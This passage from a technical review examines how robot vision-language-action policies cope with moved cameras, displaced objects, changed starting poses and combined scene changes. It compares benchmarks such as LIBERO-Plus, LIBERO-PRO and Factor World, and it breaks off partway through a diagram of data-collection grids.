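The wrist camera ranks low in the table because its middle level is only a mild change. When the mount turned by 8° and slid 20 mm, π0.5's success rate fell to 37%, and to 19% at the strongest level. The same policy still succeeded 86% of the time with the third-person camera turned by 15°.

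The lowest average for any axis and level, 15.3%, came from sending 5 commands per second instead of 20. At the normal rate, the arm completes only about 17% of each requested movement before the next command arrives, so policies learn to request large movements. At 5 commands per second, it completes about 64% and overshoots. In one replayed chunk of eight actions, the hand travelled 17.4 cm instead of 4.8 cm. Much of the drop came from acting on old images. At 5 commands per second, OpenVLA-OFT kept 9.9% of its normal success rate, but 80.3% when it processed new images every 0.4 seconds.

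Cui and colleagues left out one more fault, a delay between command and motion, because software can remove it by waiting for the arm to settle. In a pilot test, a 0.4-second delay cut OpenVLA-OFT's success from 97% to 1%.

Noise in the hand position reported to the policy had no effect on average. Some policies, such as NORA, never use that input. OpenVLA-OFT does, but its success on LIBERO-Spatial was still 97% when the reported position was completely wrong, so it apparently locates the hand in the images. Noise did reduce success when the motor controller received it. With 2 cm of noise, success was 96% when only the policy received the noisy position and 47% when the controller did.

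The larger gripper pads hurt performance for a different reason. They narrow the 7.9 cm opening by only 2 mm, but they change how the gripper holds an object. In one task, the robot picked up a mug but dropped it while carrying it.

### Camera geometry as an input

If the policy lacks the camera's position, one response is to supply it. Jiang, Ji and colleagues, in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, do this for every pixel. Each pixel looks along a straight line, or ray, through the scene. For the pixel in column $u$ and row $v$, they compute the ray's direction $d$ and a second vector $m$:

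$$d = \frac{R^\top K^{-1}\tilde u}{\lVert R^\top K^{-1}\tilde u\rVert}, \qquad m = C \times d, \qquad \tilde u = (u, v, 1)^\top$$

$K$ contains the focal length and image centre, $R$ is the camera's rotation and $C$ is its position. The direction alone can't distinguish two cameras that point the same way from different places, so $m$ is included to tell them apart. The policy receives the direction and $m$ as six extra numbers per pixel, along with the image.

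One study trained three policies on six simulated tasks, with cameras spread over a half-circle around the robot and no wrist camera. Giving the policies camera rays as input raised average success from 25% to 35% for ACT, from 17% to 28% for Diffusion Policy and from 31% to 43% for SmolVLA, a small VLA. Without rays, a policy needed several times as many training cameras to match one with rays.

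ACT gained less from the rays when the robot always stood in the same place on the same table, and more when Jiang and colleagues moved the robot relative to the table and the table relative to the floor. They conclude that policies without rays often infer the camera's position from the table and floor, which fails once those move. They also had to crop the images randomly during training, because otherwise the rays almost uniquely identified each training camera and the policy could overfit to them.

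Other researchers have found much smaller benefits. On a real arm, Lee and colleagues trained SmolVLA on three tasks and tested it from new viewpoints, with 90 attempts per method. Success was 31.1% without rays and 32.2% with them, a difference of one attempt. When they added a training objective that makes the network represent images more similarly if the arm has a similar pose, success was 38.9% without rays and 57.8% with them. A viewpoint counted as new if either the camera's position or the point it aimed at was more than 1 cm from those in training, so a new viewpoint could be very close to a training one.

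*An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (Nakura, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) found that rays didn't help at all when the cameras varied. A plausible reason given in the study is that a ray specifies a pixel's viewing direction but not the distance to the surface, and a policy needs the surface's position relative to the robot.

Rays also require *calibration*, a precise measurement of the camera's position and lens that must be repeated whenever the camera moves. If the camera is knocked and nobody notices, the input will be wrong.

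Li and colleagues' method, CamVLA, avoids this at test time. One part of the network outputs a motion $\Delta p_c$ in the camera's own coordinates, so leftward in the image is always leftward in the action. Another part estimates the rotation $R$ from the camera to the robot's base, and the robot executes $\Delta p_b = R\,\Delta p_c$. This conversion doesn't need the camera's position because the motion is relative. Training still requires calibrated cameras.

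On the real arm, CamVLA built on π0 succeeded in 79.0%, 68.0%, 55.3% and 29.3% of attempts with the camera moved by 0°, 5°, 10° and 15°. That is 13 to 16 points better than plain π0 at every angle. However, moving the camera 15° still lowered CamVLA's success rate by 50 points, compared with 47 for plain π0. At 15°, CamVLA's estimate of the camera's rotation was off by more than 9°.

### Rendering the scene from fixed views

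Another response is to undo the camera's movement before the policy receives the image. A depth camera measures the distance $s$ along each pixel's ray, which places the surface at the point $C + s\,d$. The points from all pixels form a coloured cloud in the robot's coordinates. Software can then draw this cloud from a few fixed virtual cameras, keeping the nearest point wherever several overlap. The policy receives nearly the same picture wherever the real camera stands. RVT works this way, and moving the camera barely affected it in *THE COLOSSEUM*.

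Nakura and colleagues compared this method with rays, using the same image encoder and action network for both. They also tested their own approach, which keeps the original images but attaches to each small patch its 3D position relative to the robot. The cabinet score is how far the robot opened the door, as a percentage of how far the expert opened it. The other scores are success rates.

| Information given to the policy | Cabinet, fixed cameras | Cabinet, varied cameras | Cabinet, cameras outside the training range | Pick and place a can, varied cameras | Square assembly, varied cameras |
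|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 59.1 | 39.5 | – | 68.7 | 24.0 |
| Images and rays | 63.6 | 39.5 | 29.8 | 68.0 | 22.7 |
| Images rendered from fixed views | 59.1 | 52.8 | 45.6 | 62.0 | 32.0 |
| Images with 3D positions | 69.1 | 64.4 | 51.4 | 96.7 | 29.3 |

Rendering helped with the cabinet and assembly tasks but not with the can task. A known weakness of rendering is that a camera captures only the near side of objects, so the redrawn image has holes. An encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs has had no training on images like that. Attaching 3D positions to the original images avoids the holes, which may be why that method did much better on the can task.

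Both methods need calibration and a depth measurement for every pixel. When Nakura and colleagues added errors to a trained policy's inputs, the policy using 3D positions tolerated calibration errors of about 1 cm and 1°, but performed worse with noisier depth readings. Using 3D positions also beat both rays and rendering on a real arm opening microwaves, with 30 attempts per method. The cameras were in positions not specified when generating the simulated training data.

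Nakura and colleagues also tested DP3, a policy that works directly on the points, without images. Its cabinet score fell only from 50.9 to 43.9 when the cameras varied, but it was the weaker policy throughout, even though it received perfect information about which points belonged to the cabinet. According to *RayViT* (2026), point-based policies still depend on the calibration of their depth cameras and generalize only modestly to new viewpoints.

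*AnyCamVLA* does not use depth. A separate network converts images from the moved cameras into those the training cameras would have recorded, and the policy needs no retraining. With the third-person camera moved by up to 15 cm and 60° on LIBERO, this raised π0.5's success rate from 69.9% to 94.5%. It worked less well for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Object, raising success from 45.5% to 69.6%.

Heo and colleagues had to train the image generator further on 491 simulated scenes to suit LIBERO's graphics, though this took no robot demonstrations. The method also requires the positions of the old and new cameras, so calibration is still necessary.

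### Training on varied views

The simplest response, at least at test time, is to record or render the demonstrations from many cameras, since the policy then needs no calibration or depth. The pixel rule no longer fits the data, because the same pixel column corresponds to different places in different recordings. To lower its loss, the policy has to use something else in the image, such as the robot's base, to infer the camera's position.

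Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO demonstrations in altered scenes and trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 of the replays. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The training cameras differed from the test cameras by 5°, so this result mostly measures how well the policy interpolates between views it has trained on.

Handling camera angles between the training views gets harder as those views get farther apart. Li and colleagues trained π0 on simulated cameras spaced 15°, 30° or 45° apart and tested it on the angles in between. Its success rates were 33.2%, 25.5% and 16.8%, respectively. CamVLA's success rate also fell, from 52.3% to 40.0% to 26.3%, even when it was given the cameras' true positions. Part of the difficulty must therefore be that objects look different from a new angle, even when the geometry is known.

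*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) adds a second training objective that penalises a policy for choosing different motions from two views of the same scene. It reports better results than training on varied cameras alone, including at camera positions outside the training pairs.

Training on varied camera views can also lower performance in other conditions. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 third-person viewpoints per demonstration. The fine-tuned model did much better than the original under large camera shifts (86.2% against 45.0%) but worse under small ones (87.6% against 92.4%). In a pilot by Cui and colleagues, training OpenVLA-OFT on randomly placed cameras improved its camera scores on two suites, but its normal success rate on LIBERO-Long fell to 69%. Adding more long demonstrations raised that rate to 85% but erased most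 of the camera gains.

Training on altered scenes also helps only with the kinds of change included in the training. Cui and colleagues tested the OpenVLA-OFT model that Fei and colleagues had trained this way. Averaged over the five levels, it succeeded in 78.7% of attempts with the third-person camera moved, compared with 59.0% for the ordinary version. With the wrist camera moved, which its training had not included, it succeeded in 72.3% of attempts, compared with 73.0% for the ordinary version. The two versions were also within 2 percentage points of each other on rotated motions, control rate and the other hardware changes.

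## Object position and the robot's starting pose

If a bottle of salad dressing is moved, the policy has to work out a new reach, because the old motion now ends over an empty patch of table. This is true even though the image may change less than it would with a new tablecloth. Turning the camera also shifts the bottle in the image, but the bottle stays in the same place on the table.

The geometry is simple. Let the matrix $T_o$ be an object's *pose*, meaning its position and orientation, and let $T_{e,t}$ be the hand's pose at step $t$ of a successful grasp. If the object moves to a new pose $\tilde T_o$, the same grasp works again when the hand keeps its old pose relative to the object:

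$$\tilde T_{e,t} = \tilde T_o\,T_o^{-1}\,T_{e,t}$$

A new lamp or tablecloth leaves the object's pose unchanged ($\tilde T_o = T_o$), so the demonstrated motion is still correct. If the bottle moves 14 cm to the left, every hand position in the grasp must shift 14 cm to the left too. A new starting pose for the arm doesn't change the grasp, but the arm has to reach it from a place where no demonstration began.

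### How little the objects move in training

LIBERO gives a policy almost no practice with varied object positions. *ManipScope* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reports that LIBERO draws an object's starting position from a 5 cm square in LIBERO-Object and mostly from a 2 cm square in LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Goal. Across the ten LIBERO-Object tasks, the target stands in one of only two places. RoboTwin, the two-armed benchmark that *ManipScope* builds on, uses a region of 56 by 13 cm.

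LIBERO's gripper leaves about 1.5 cm on each side of a 5 cm wide bottle. If the bottle can start anywhere in a 2 cm square, a policy that always reached for the square's centre would be off by at most 1 cm along the direction in which the fingers close, so it could grasp the bottle every time without locating it. In a 5 cm square the error can reach 2.5 cm, so the policy would sometimes need to use the images to make a small correction.

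### Moving the target by a measured distance

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO to test larger changes. It alters the objects' look or size, their starting positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, or the surroundings. Experimenters can combine all of these except the task changes. In the original study, the researchers ran 50 attempts per task with OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5.

One of its experiments moved only the object that the robot had to pick up. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the shift exceeded 0.2 "units", and π0.5 kept working until about 0.4. The paper does not define the unit, but Singh and Kanjilal found in the released scene files that each step of 0.1 moves the object 7 cm along one axis of the table, so the thresholds are 14 cm and about 28 cm.

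They then tested the official π0.5 and their own policy, RageVLA, on these scenes, which exist only for LIBERO-Object. RageVLA receives a list of object positions as input. Each figure below is a success rate over 200 attempts.

| Shift of the target | π0.5, along x | RageVLA, along x | π0.5, along y | RageVLA, along y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.5% | 100% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91.0% | 98.0% | 92.0% | 99.5% |
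| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88.0% | 61.0% | 94.0% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% | 18.5% | 83.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% | 7.0% | 49.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 44.5% | 0% | 26.0% |

In the second row, a hand that exactly repeated the demonstrated path would miss by 7 cm, far more than the gripper's margin for error. π0.5 still succeeded more than 90% of the time, so it must adjust its reach to what the cameras show. But it can adjust only over a short range, and at 28 cm it almost always failed.

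Some attempts at the largest shifts are impossible. At 35 cm along x, the object starts beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. Along y, one task at 28 cm begins with the basket beyond the table's edge. At 35 cm the same thing happens in four tasks, and the scene file for a fifth does not load. Without those attempts, RageVLA succeeded 83% of the time at 35 cm along x, and along y it succeeded 55% of the time at 28 cm and 52% at 35 cm. π0.5 still had no successes at 35 cm. Faulty scenes therefore explain part of the drop at the largest shifts, but not the collapse of OpenVLA and π0 just past 14 cm.

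### Swapping objects

The position score that papers usually quote from LIBERO-PRO comes from a different test, which swaps the starting positions of an object in the task and another object. How far the objects move depends on the pair. If the target is swapped, the test both moves it and puts a distractor in its old position.

The table gives success rates on this test. Singh and Kanjilal collected the first six rows from the benchmark's leaderboard. Grant, Rothenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints*, measured both MolmoAct2, a newer VLA, and SPARK, their own system, which plans with a language model and does not learn from demonstrations.

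| Position score (%) | Goal | Spatial | Long | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NORA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X-VLA | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| MolmoAct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| π0.5 | 38 | 20 | 8 | 17 |
| MolmoAct2 | 29.0 | 23.0 | – | 47.2 |
| RageVLA | 36 | 53 | 51 | 94 |
| SPARK | 62.2 | 78.8 | – | 84.0 |

Zhou and colleagues say in their abstract that performance collapses to 0.0%, which is true of OpenVLA and π0 but not of π0.5. The π0.5 scores seem fairly stable across reruns. Singh and Kanjilal got 19.5% on LIBERO-Object, where the published score is 17%, and cite an independent rerun that averaged 27% over the four suites, where the published average is 21%.

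LIBERO-PRO's overall score averages over every kind of change, so OpenVLA gets 52% even though it never succeeded on the position or task changes. Singh and Kanjilal point out that recolouring an object or rewording the instruction doesn't change the correct motion.

Practice in the original layout does not help a policy handle swapped objects either. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on one demonstration per task, then let it improve by trial and error. This raised its success rate on five LIBERO-Long tasks from 38.9% to 88.7%. When two objects swapped places, the policy failed every attempt on all five tasks, with or without the trial-and-error training.

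### Added objects and moved targets

The layout factor in LIBERO-Plus combines scenes with added objects, drawn from a set of 416, and scenes with a displaced target. Fei and colleagues scored the two separately for π0, π0-FAST, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA. Success fell only slightly when objects were added but a great deal when the target was displaced. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models have learned where targets usually are instead of what they look like.

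The moves have to keep the instruction true, so a bowl described as next to the cookie box has to stay next to it. This may be why layout changes did so little harm on LIBERO-Spatial, where π0 succeeded in 89.1% of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in 93.9%, compared with 44.7% and 59.1% on LIBERO-Goal. The target never moved in many of the layout factor's scenes, which may also help explain why π0.5 scored 85.7% on that factor but only 8% to 38% on LIBERO-PRO's swaps.

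Morgan and colleagues randomised the objects' starting poses in Colosseum V2. ACT's success rate fell 21.8% with one arm and 40.9% with two, while π0.5's fell 12.9% and 51.4%. The last figure must be relative to the original success rate, because π0.5 averaged only 12.6% with two arms before the change. Random poses reduced success the most among the physical changes. Making the handled object larger had little effect or made the task easier.

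Morgan and colleagues suspect that performance drops more with two arms because the policy has more joints to control and more spatial relations to track. They add that the two-armed policies command joint angles while the one-armed policies command hand poses, which may also matter. When an object moves, the correct hand pose shifts by the same amount, but the joint angles needed to reach it change in a more complicated way.

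### Starting the arm somewhere else

Fei and colleagues varied the robot's starting pose by changing the arm's joint angles by a total of 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians, which would be about 6° to 29° across all the joints. Each of their ten models failed more than half of these attempts.

The wrist camera helped policies when the outside camera moved, but it does not help when the robot's starting pose changes, and it may even hurt. Of two versions of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites, the one with both cameras succeeded in 21.7% of attempts and the one without the wrist camera in 38.7%. A likely reason is that a new starting pose changes everything the wrist camera sees, while only the arm changes in the outside camera's view. Each version is a single trained model, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

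Whether a policy outputs relative movements or absolute positions probably matters too. A policy that has memorised the small steps that carry the hand to the bottle will end 10 cm to the right of the bottle if the hand starts 10 cm to the right. A policy that has memorised the bottle's position in the robot's coordinates would still reach it, but would miss if the bottle moved. X-VLA outputs absolute positions, and its scores fit this account. It scores 89.7% under changed starting poses on LIBERO-Plus, but at most 2% on any of LIBERO-PRO's swaps. However, π0.5 outputs relative movements and still scores 77.5% under changed starting poses.

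The extra training data that greatly improved OpenVLA-OFT on camera changes did not include moved targets or new starting poses. Fei and colleagues made this data by replaying recorded actions, which suits changes that don't require a different motion. They left out changes to object poses because they could not reliably generate the motions needed. After the extra training, the model still succeeded only 30.3% of the time when the robot's starting pose changed.

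### Objects that move during the attempt

All these tests change the scene before the robot starts, but several benchmarks from 2026 change it while the robot is working. Grant and colleagues describe three of them. LIBERO-MAX runs each scenario with and without a single edit partway through, such as moving the target or camera. These edits lowered the success of fourteen policies by 11.0 to 25.7 points. LIBERO-Pro2.0 has twenty such edits, which lowered success by 26.5 points on average. LIBERO-Dynamic keeps objects moving at three speeds, and the simulation does not pause while the policy computes its next action. The results for the first two benchmarks combine moved targets with other edits, so they do not isolate the effect of position.

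Grant and colleagues varied only the object's position in their own experiment with SPARK. In SPARK, a language model writes a plan as a sequence of skills applied to named objects, an image-segmentation model finds each object, and a depth measurement gives its 3D location. They slid the target object by up to 10 cm over 40 simulator steps, at one of three moments in the attempt, and ran 150 attempts per condition. The table gives the number of successes.

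| Shift during the attempt | Scripted plan, no recovery | Same plan, with recovery | Language model's plan, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 117 | 123 | 123 |
| 2 cm | 87 | 101 | 109 |
| 5 cm | 14 | 84 | 99 |
| 10 cm | 3 | 90 | 107 |

The first column shows what happens when the robot acts on an outdated position. A 2 cm slip caused 30 extra failures, and a 5 cm slip made most attempts fail. With recovery, the robot looks for the objects again while moving and retries with updated positions when a grasp fails. The plan never changes in the second column, so the whole gain comes from updated positions. Two of the ten tasks still failed almost every time at 10 cm because the system mistook a similar-looking object for the target.

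A learned policy that processes new images every second or so should be able to re-aim in the same way, but only if it has learned to aim at the object. Chen and colleagues' small policy re-aimed when they moved the cup or plate by hand.

### What the better systems do differently

The strongest results on LIBERO-PRO come from systems that locate the objects first and then work out the motion. SPARK averaged 75% on the three position tests in the table, compared with 25% for π0.5. Language-model agents do better if they have time to practise. Grant and colleagues report that ASPIRE, which writes and debugs a separate program for each task, reached 98.9% over six settings, three with changed positions and three with changed tasks. It took 46 minutes and cost $10.80 per task. OpenRUA reached 91.8% without practice, but could spend up to four hours on one attempt with the simulator paused.

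The comparison between these systems and π0 and π0.5 is uneven. SPARK receives depth measurements and the cameras' exact positions, which the VLAs do not, and Grant and colleagues developed its rules for finding objects using the same position and task settings as the comparison. But SPARK also worked on a real arm, completing 38 of 40 attempts when they moved objects by hand in front of the arm.

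RageVLA is closer to an ordinary policy, since it is a 210-million-parameter network trained on demonstrations. Singh and Kanjilal changed both its training data and its input. They cut LIBERO's demonstrations into phases such as approach, grasp and place, moved and turned the objects at random, and converted each phase with the formula at the start of this section. They then ran every new motion in the simulator and trained the policy on 132,610 of those that completed the task. Fei and colleagues had found this kind of data hard to generate.

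The policy's input includes a list of each object's type, position and orientation, which a small detector produces from the outside camera's image. The detector's position error is typically under 3 mm. Singh and Kanjilal tested whether the policy uses this list by shuffling the listed positions among the objects while leaving the images correct. In the original LIBERO-Object layouts, where a memorised motion would have worked, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%.

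The list is only part of the explanation, though. When Singh and Kanjilal removed it, success stayed at 96.5% in the original layouts and fell to 69% in the swapped ones, still far above π0.5's 19.5%. The varied training data probably explains much of that advantage, because without the list the policy had to find the target from the rest of its input, mainly features of the camera images. Training a version with only one of the two changes would settle the matter, but Singh and Kanjilal did not do this.

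Object positions may help less as a training signal than as an input. *PDRVLA* (2026) adds supervision from object poses to a VLA and reports 93.05% success on the LIBERO-Plus variants made from LIBERO-Object, compared with 92.85% for the baseline. These averages cover all seven factors, so the gain on displaced targets alone could be larger.

Explicit positions also bring back the camera problem from the previous section. RageVLA's detector needs the camera's exact position to convert pixels into places on the table, so knocking the camera would presumably make every position in the list wrong. The detector also recognises only LIBERO's objects, and Singh and Kanjilal have tested the policy only in simulation.

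### Could the policy simply lack the motion?

A policy trained only on reaches into one 5 cm square has no examples of a reach 28 cm beyond it. The arm would be in a different configuration, and the grasp might need a different angle. The policy might therefore fail because it can't make the motion, even if it has detected the bottle's new position. If so, a position score measures how much of the table the demonstrations covered and is weak evidence of how the policy perceives the scene.

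A policy may fail on a displaced object because the arm can't make the required motion. Singh and Kanjilal checked for this by counting unreachable objects. With objects displaced 28 cm along x, they found no impossible attempts, and RageVLA succeeded 86.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% for π0.5. RageVLA's success shows that the arm can do the task, but not that π0.5 had learned the motion, because RageVLA had trained on displaced objects.

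A better control gives the policy no further training and helps it only with the reach. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with π0 on a real arm in *Affordance Field Intervention*. Their software finds the target with a language model, a segmentation model and a depth camera, and detects when the hand stops far from it, often because the arm has gone to where the target used to be. It then backs the hand up, moves it to points nearer the target, and lets π0 propose motions from there. The table shows successes in 20 attempts for three of the tasks.

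| Task | π0, usual position | π0, new position | π0 with guidance, usual position | π0 with guidance, new position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a carrot in a pot | 17 | 6 | 20 | 13 |
| Take the lid off a pot | 20 | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| Put a pen in a slot | 16 | 11 | 19 | 16 |

Across the three tasks, guidance raised success at new positions from 25 to 41 of 60 attempts. In those extra successes, π0 could evidently handle the object once the software had brought the hand close. Because the software supplied much of the missing reach, the experiment doesn't show that π0 could have made the whole motion unaided. Guidance also raised success at the usual positions, from 53 to 59, so a small part of the gain is unrelated to displacement. The 19 remaining failures at new positions could still be due to missing skill.

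Kowshik and colleagues changed the amount of practice instead. They moved target objects by 5, 10 or 20 cm, with small rotations, and gradually widened the range of starting positions while the policy practised by trial and error. At large shifts, this closed most of the gap between a policy that had begun with one demonstration and one trained on 50, without any new demonstrations. The result partly supports the objection, because the policy did need experience with the new positions, but it didn't need a new kind of manipulation. When they replaced an object with one that needed a different grasp, performance dropped sharply even after practice.

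Displacement studies could borrow another check from the ManipScope benchmark. Li and colleagues link every test scene to the training tasks whose skills it reuses, and first test whether a policy can do those tasks. π0 almost never could, so they left it out of their conclusions about whether policies follow instructions. For a displaced bottle, a similar check would confirm that the policy already reaches that part of the table in some other task. If it does and still misses the bottle, an inability to reach that area is no longer a good explanation.

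## Combined factors and variety in the training data

When someone moves a robot to another kitchen, the light, the counter and the camera angle all change at once. Single-factor results help there only if they can be used to predict how much several changes together will lower the success rate. Xie and colleagues concluded that most pairs of factors do not compound, so researchers can study factors one at a time. Fei and colleagues concluded that generalization is "intrinsically non-decomposable". The two groups tested different policies and compared the combined result with different baselines.

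### Two measures of the same drop

Xie and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of the seven factors in their Factor World experiments. For factors $A$ and $B$, their measure can be written as

$$D_{AB} = \frac{P_{AB}}{\min(P_A, P_B)} - 1$$

Here $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the success rates after changing one factor, and $P_{AB}$ is the rate after changing both. $D$ compares $P_{AB}$ with the success rate under the more harmful factor alone, so zero means that the other change did no extra damage. For 16 of the 21 pairs, $D$ lay between −6% and 6%. Among the other five, adding distractors to new object textures or to new lighting gave a higher success rate than the more harmful factor alone.

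The real robot succeeded in 19 of 36 attempts with new table paper alone. Adding a new background gave 20 successes, and adding new distractors gave 18.

Fei and colleagues used OpenVLA-OFT and six of their seven factors, leaving out the wording of the instruction. They made 2,000 attempts for each factor and each of the 15 pairs. Write $s_{00}$ for the success rate with nothing changed, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ for the rates with one factor changed, $s_{11}$ for the rate with both changed, and $S$ for the sum of all four. Their measure is a covariance calculated over the successful attempts only:

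$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}}{S} - \frac{s_{10}+s_{11}}{S}\cdot\frac{s_{01}+s_{11}}{S} = \frac{s_{00}\,s_{11} - s_{10}\,s_{01}}{S^2}$$

The right-hand form follows from multiplying out, and it makes the baseline easier to see. $\Delta$ is zero exactly when

$$\frac{s_{11}}{s_{00}} = \frac{s_{10}}{s_{00}}\cdot\frac{s_{01}}{s_{00}}$$

In words, the share of successes that survives both changes equals the product of the shares that survive each one.

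Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time normally, 60% of the time under either change and 40% under both. Then

$$D = \frac{0.4}{0.6} - 1 = -33\%, \qquad \Delta = \frac{0.4}{2.5} - \frac{1.0}{2.5}\cdot\frac{1.0}{2.5} = 0.16 - 0.16 = 0$$

By the first formula, the additional change eliminates a third of the remaining successes, but by the covariance, the two changes don't interact. Adding up the lost points would predict a success rate of 90 − 30 − 30 = 30%, which is 10 points below the 40% here.

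Each of these baselines is right under a different assumption. The success rate under both changes equals the rate under the harsher change alone if that change also ruins every attempt the milder one would. It equals the product of the two separate rates if the changes ruin attempts independently. If it falls below the product, the changes make each other worse.

When the losses are independent, $D$ is the proportion of successes that the milder factor eliminates by itself, so $D$ is near zero whenever that factor is nearly harmless. In Factor World, 15 of the 21 pairs include lighting, distractors or backgrounds, the three mildest factors, so many of the 16 results near zero may be consistent with independent losses.

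The real-robot counts also can't show whether the harder factor alone determines the success rate or the two factors cause independent losses. With table paper and distractors, the robot succeeded in 18 of 36 trials, where the harder factor alone predicts 19 successes and independent losses predict about 17. With table paper and a new background, it succeeded 20 times, and the predictions are 19 and 18.

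### Pairs of changes in LIBERO-Plus

The results of Fei and colleagues are easier to interpret because the losses from changing one factor are large and chance plays a small role. The table shows six of their pairs of factors. The prediction for independent losses uses OpenVLA-OFT's normal success rate of 97.1%.

| Pair | Harder change alone | Prediction if losses are independent | Both changes | $D$ |
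|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light and background | 82.1% | 72.5% | 67.1% | −18% |
| Layout and light | 71.8% | 60.7% | 57.2% | −20% |
| Background and sensor noise | 71.5% | 63.1% | 51.1% | −29% |
| Background and camera | 57.3% | 50.6% | 37.7% | −34% |
| Starting pose and sensor noise | 39.1% | 28.8% | 22.2% | −43% |
| Starting pose and camera | 39.1% | 23.1% | 19.1% | −51% |

Across all 15 pairs, $D$ runs from −18% to −51%, so no pair falls in the band where Xie and colleagues found most of theirs. The choice of formula therefore doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The policies, tasks and sizes of the changes all differ, and Xie and colleagues trained on deliberately varied scenes, whereas OpenVLA-OFT was trained on nearly identical ones.

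If the two changes in each pair reduced success independently, $D$ would range from −12% to −41%, so independent losses account for most of the extra damage. The rest comes from interaction between the changes, which left every pair 3 to 13 points below the independent prediction. Fei and colleagues found this shortfall statistically significant for 12 pairs, and the three exceptions all include altered light. Their test uses only the successes; when the failures are counted as well, those three pairs are also significant.

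The largest shortfall, 13 points, came from changing the background and the camera together. Jiang and colleagues found that policies often infer the camera's position from the table and floor, which may explain this result. If OpenVLA-OFT infers the camera's position this way, a new background removes the information it needs most when the camera has moved. Fei and colleagues did not test this explanation.

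### Many changes at once

*THE COLOSSEUM* includes a test with every applicable perturbation applied at once, and success fell by at least 75% relative to the unchanged scenes. PerAct's success rate dropped from 34.5% to 6.4%. The most damaging single visual change, a new table texture, had lowered it only to 23.2%, so the worst single visual factor was a poor predictor of the combined effect.

The collapse is fairly close to what we would expect if each factor reduced success independently. Multiplying the shares of successes that remain after changing each of just seven factors (the colours of the target, light and table, the textures of the table and walls, distractors and the camera) gives about 9.6%. The other seven factors, which include the objects' sizes and friction, would presumably lower that further. This is a rough calculation on averages over 20 tasks, but it suggests that little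 or no interaction between factors is needed to explain the collapse. For example, ten independent changes that each preserved 90% of successes would together preserve only about 35%.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests five policies on 20 combinations of two or three changes. Like Xie and colleagues, it uses the most harmful single change as the baseline, but it reports the difference in percentage points. It concludes that robustness to single changes does not reliably carry over to combinations. Its most striking example combines a new object colour with a new shape and position for an opening that something has to go into. Every policy's success rate was at least 70% under each change alone, but between 9% and 13% when the changes were combined.

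That result may reflect the test scenes more than the policies. Five quite different policies had nearly the same success rate, and two of them scored exactly 12.5%, the score a policy would get by always solving one of the eight test tasks and never the others. Success rates for other combinations look too high. When an object blocked the destination partway through the task, the policies succeeded in only 15% to 21% of attempts, but when the robot's own state changed as well, they succeeded in 60% to 81%. An extra disturbance should not make the task easier, so the combined tests probably blocked the destination differently or used different tasks. Until someone checks this, the benchmark's single-factor results are more trustworthy than its combined results.

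### More variety without more demonstrations

How much a change harms a policy also depends on the scenes in its training data. The generalization gaps in Factor World shrank sharply when the demonstrations came from 100 environments instead of five, even though Xie and colleagues kept the total number of demonstrations fixed, at 2,000 for the block-to-goal task and 1,000 for each of the other two. The policy for the block task generalized far better with 20 demonstrations from each of 100 environments than with 400 from each of five.

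Each environment had its own value for every factor, so light, textures, table position and camera position all varied together. A policy trained in five environments can lower its loss by basing its motions on features of those five. This is much harder with 100 environments, which makes the object's position the more reliable cue.

Few people can rebuild a real scene 100 times, so Xie and colleagues also tried easier ways to add variety, including editing the training images. *Random cropping* trims each image at random, which shifts everything by a few pixels. Random recolouring changes brightness, hue and contrast, and they combined it with noise and blanked-out patches. On the real robot, cropping helped most with new camera angles and new table textures. The gain for camera angles makes sense, since turning a camera slightly also shifts the image, but they found the gain for table textures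 surprising. Recolouring also helped with table textures.

Neither edit solved the problem. The policy trained with both edits still lost 46 points when the camera was turned and 39 when the table paper was changed.

Demonstrations of other tasks also added variety. Only 35.2% of the 115,000 real-robot demonstrations came from the setting in which Xie and colleagues tested the policy. The rest showed tasks such as opening a fridge or operating a cereal dispenser. A policy trained only on the 35.2% did about as well in unchanged scenes as one trained on all the demonstrations, but considerably worse when the scene changed.

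The full dataset is also larger, so for a fairer comparison they thinned it evenly to the size of the smaller one, about 40,000 demonstrations. Only about 14,000 of these came from the test setting, but the resulting policy matched the one trained on 40,000 relevant demonstrations on most factors. The main exception was new distractors, where it succeeded in 16 of 36 attempts, compared with 27 for the other policy. Demonstrations of opening a fridge may show the robot many new backgrounds but give it little practice at picking one named object out of several.

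### Recording some combinations instead of all

Varying several factors takes many recordings because the number of combinations multiplies. With four forks and four table heights, there are 16 scenes to record. In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) studied whether a collector needs to record all of them. A policy that has learned each fork at some height and each height with some fork may be able to handle new pairings of those forks and heights. This ability is called *compositional generalization*.

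The study compared several ways of choosing which scenes to record. In the grids below, each column is a fork and each row is a table height. A filled square is a scene that the collector records, and a dot is a scene that the policy must generalize to without training data from it.

```
Complete      L             Stair         Diagonal

■ ■ ■ ■       ■ ■ ■ ■       ■ ■ · ·       ■ · · ·
■ ■ ■ ■       ■ · · ·       · ■ ■ ·       · ■ · ·
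■ ■ ■ ■       ■ · · ·       · · ■ ■       · · ■ ·
■ ■ ■ ■       ■ · · ·       · · · ■       · · · ■
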